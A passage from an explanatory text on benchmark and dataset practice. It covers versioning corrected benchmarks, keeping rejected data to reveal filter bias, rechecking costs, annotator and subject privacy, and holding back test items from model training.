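Researchers can also use rejected data to find a skew that nobody thought to look for. In an interview with Zhao and colleagues, one dataset builder described quality filters that removed African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular because it wasn't "perfect English." If the builder keeps the rejected texts, others can later measure how often this happened.

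### Versions of a corrected benchmark

A score is hard to interpret if the benchmark has changed and the paper doesn't state which version it used. The invented model above scores 85.0% on one version and 93.3% on another, a larger difference than usually separates the leading models. Each new version needs its own version number and a list of changes with reasons, and items that remain should keep the same identifiers. The old version should stay available so that others can reproduce earlier results.

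Brunello and colleagues released their corrected formulas with an explanation of each correction. They tagged ambiguous sentences instead of deleting them, and also tagged conclusions that require background knowledge the story doesn't state. Other researchers can then keep or exclude the tagged items.

Corrections still may not reach everyone who uses the data. Land and Bikel found errors from GSM8K in newer benchmarks built from it. The dataset builders Zhao and colleagues interviewed said they couldn't track who was using their work. They could count citations, but they couldn't easily tell whether a paper had used the data or only mentioned the idea.

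A dataset of links to posts or photos can also change without anyone editing it, because items disappear as links break or platforms close. Some of the builders worried about this because the losses can unbalance a dataset. A builder who keeps a versioned list of the available items can at least measure the change.

### Why researchers don't publish everything

Checking and documenting a benchmark takes time. If two experts each spend two minutes per item, rechecking 500 items takes about 33 hours of combined work. Collecting several labels per item also leaves less money for new items. Benchmark builders who expect reviewers to care mainly about the number of items have little reason to pay for extra labels.

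Privacy limits what projects can release about workers. Suppose a project uses 30 workers and publishes each one's answers with their age group, gender and region. With five age groups, two genders and four regions, there are 40 possible combinations, and many workers would have one that nobody else shares. Someone who knew that a colleague had taken part could find all of that colleague's answers, including opinions on sensitive topics.

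Sometimes researchers never have this information. People interviewed by Zhao and colleagues said that companies supplying annotators may withhold the annotators' locations and demographics, and that asking about some personal attributes may be illegal in certain countries. One couldn't get exact pay figures because the supplier treated them as confidential.

Privacy can also concern the people in the data. *They Are Not the Same* (2026), which presents a dataset about the causes of emotions, released only the labels, item identifiers, training and test split, and metadata needed to repeat its analysis. It added no names, demographic details or contact information. The annotators were members of the research team, so this policy mainly protected the people in the data.

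Another drawback of publishing the items and corrected answers is that models may later train on them, so Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items private. A builder can still publish the filtering rules, retention rates and recheck results for those items, since none of these reveal an answer.
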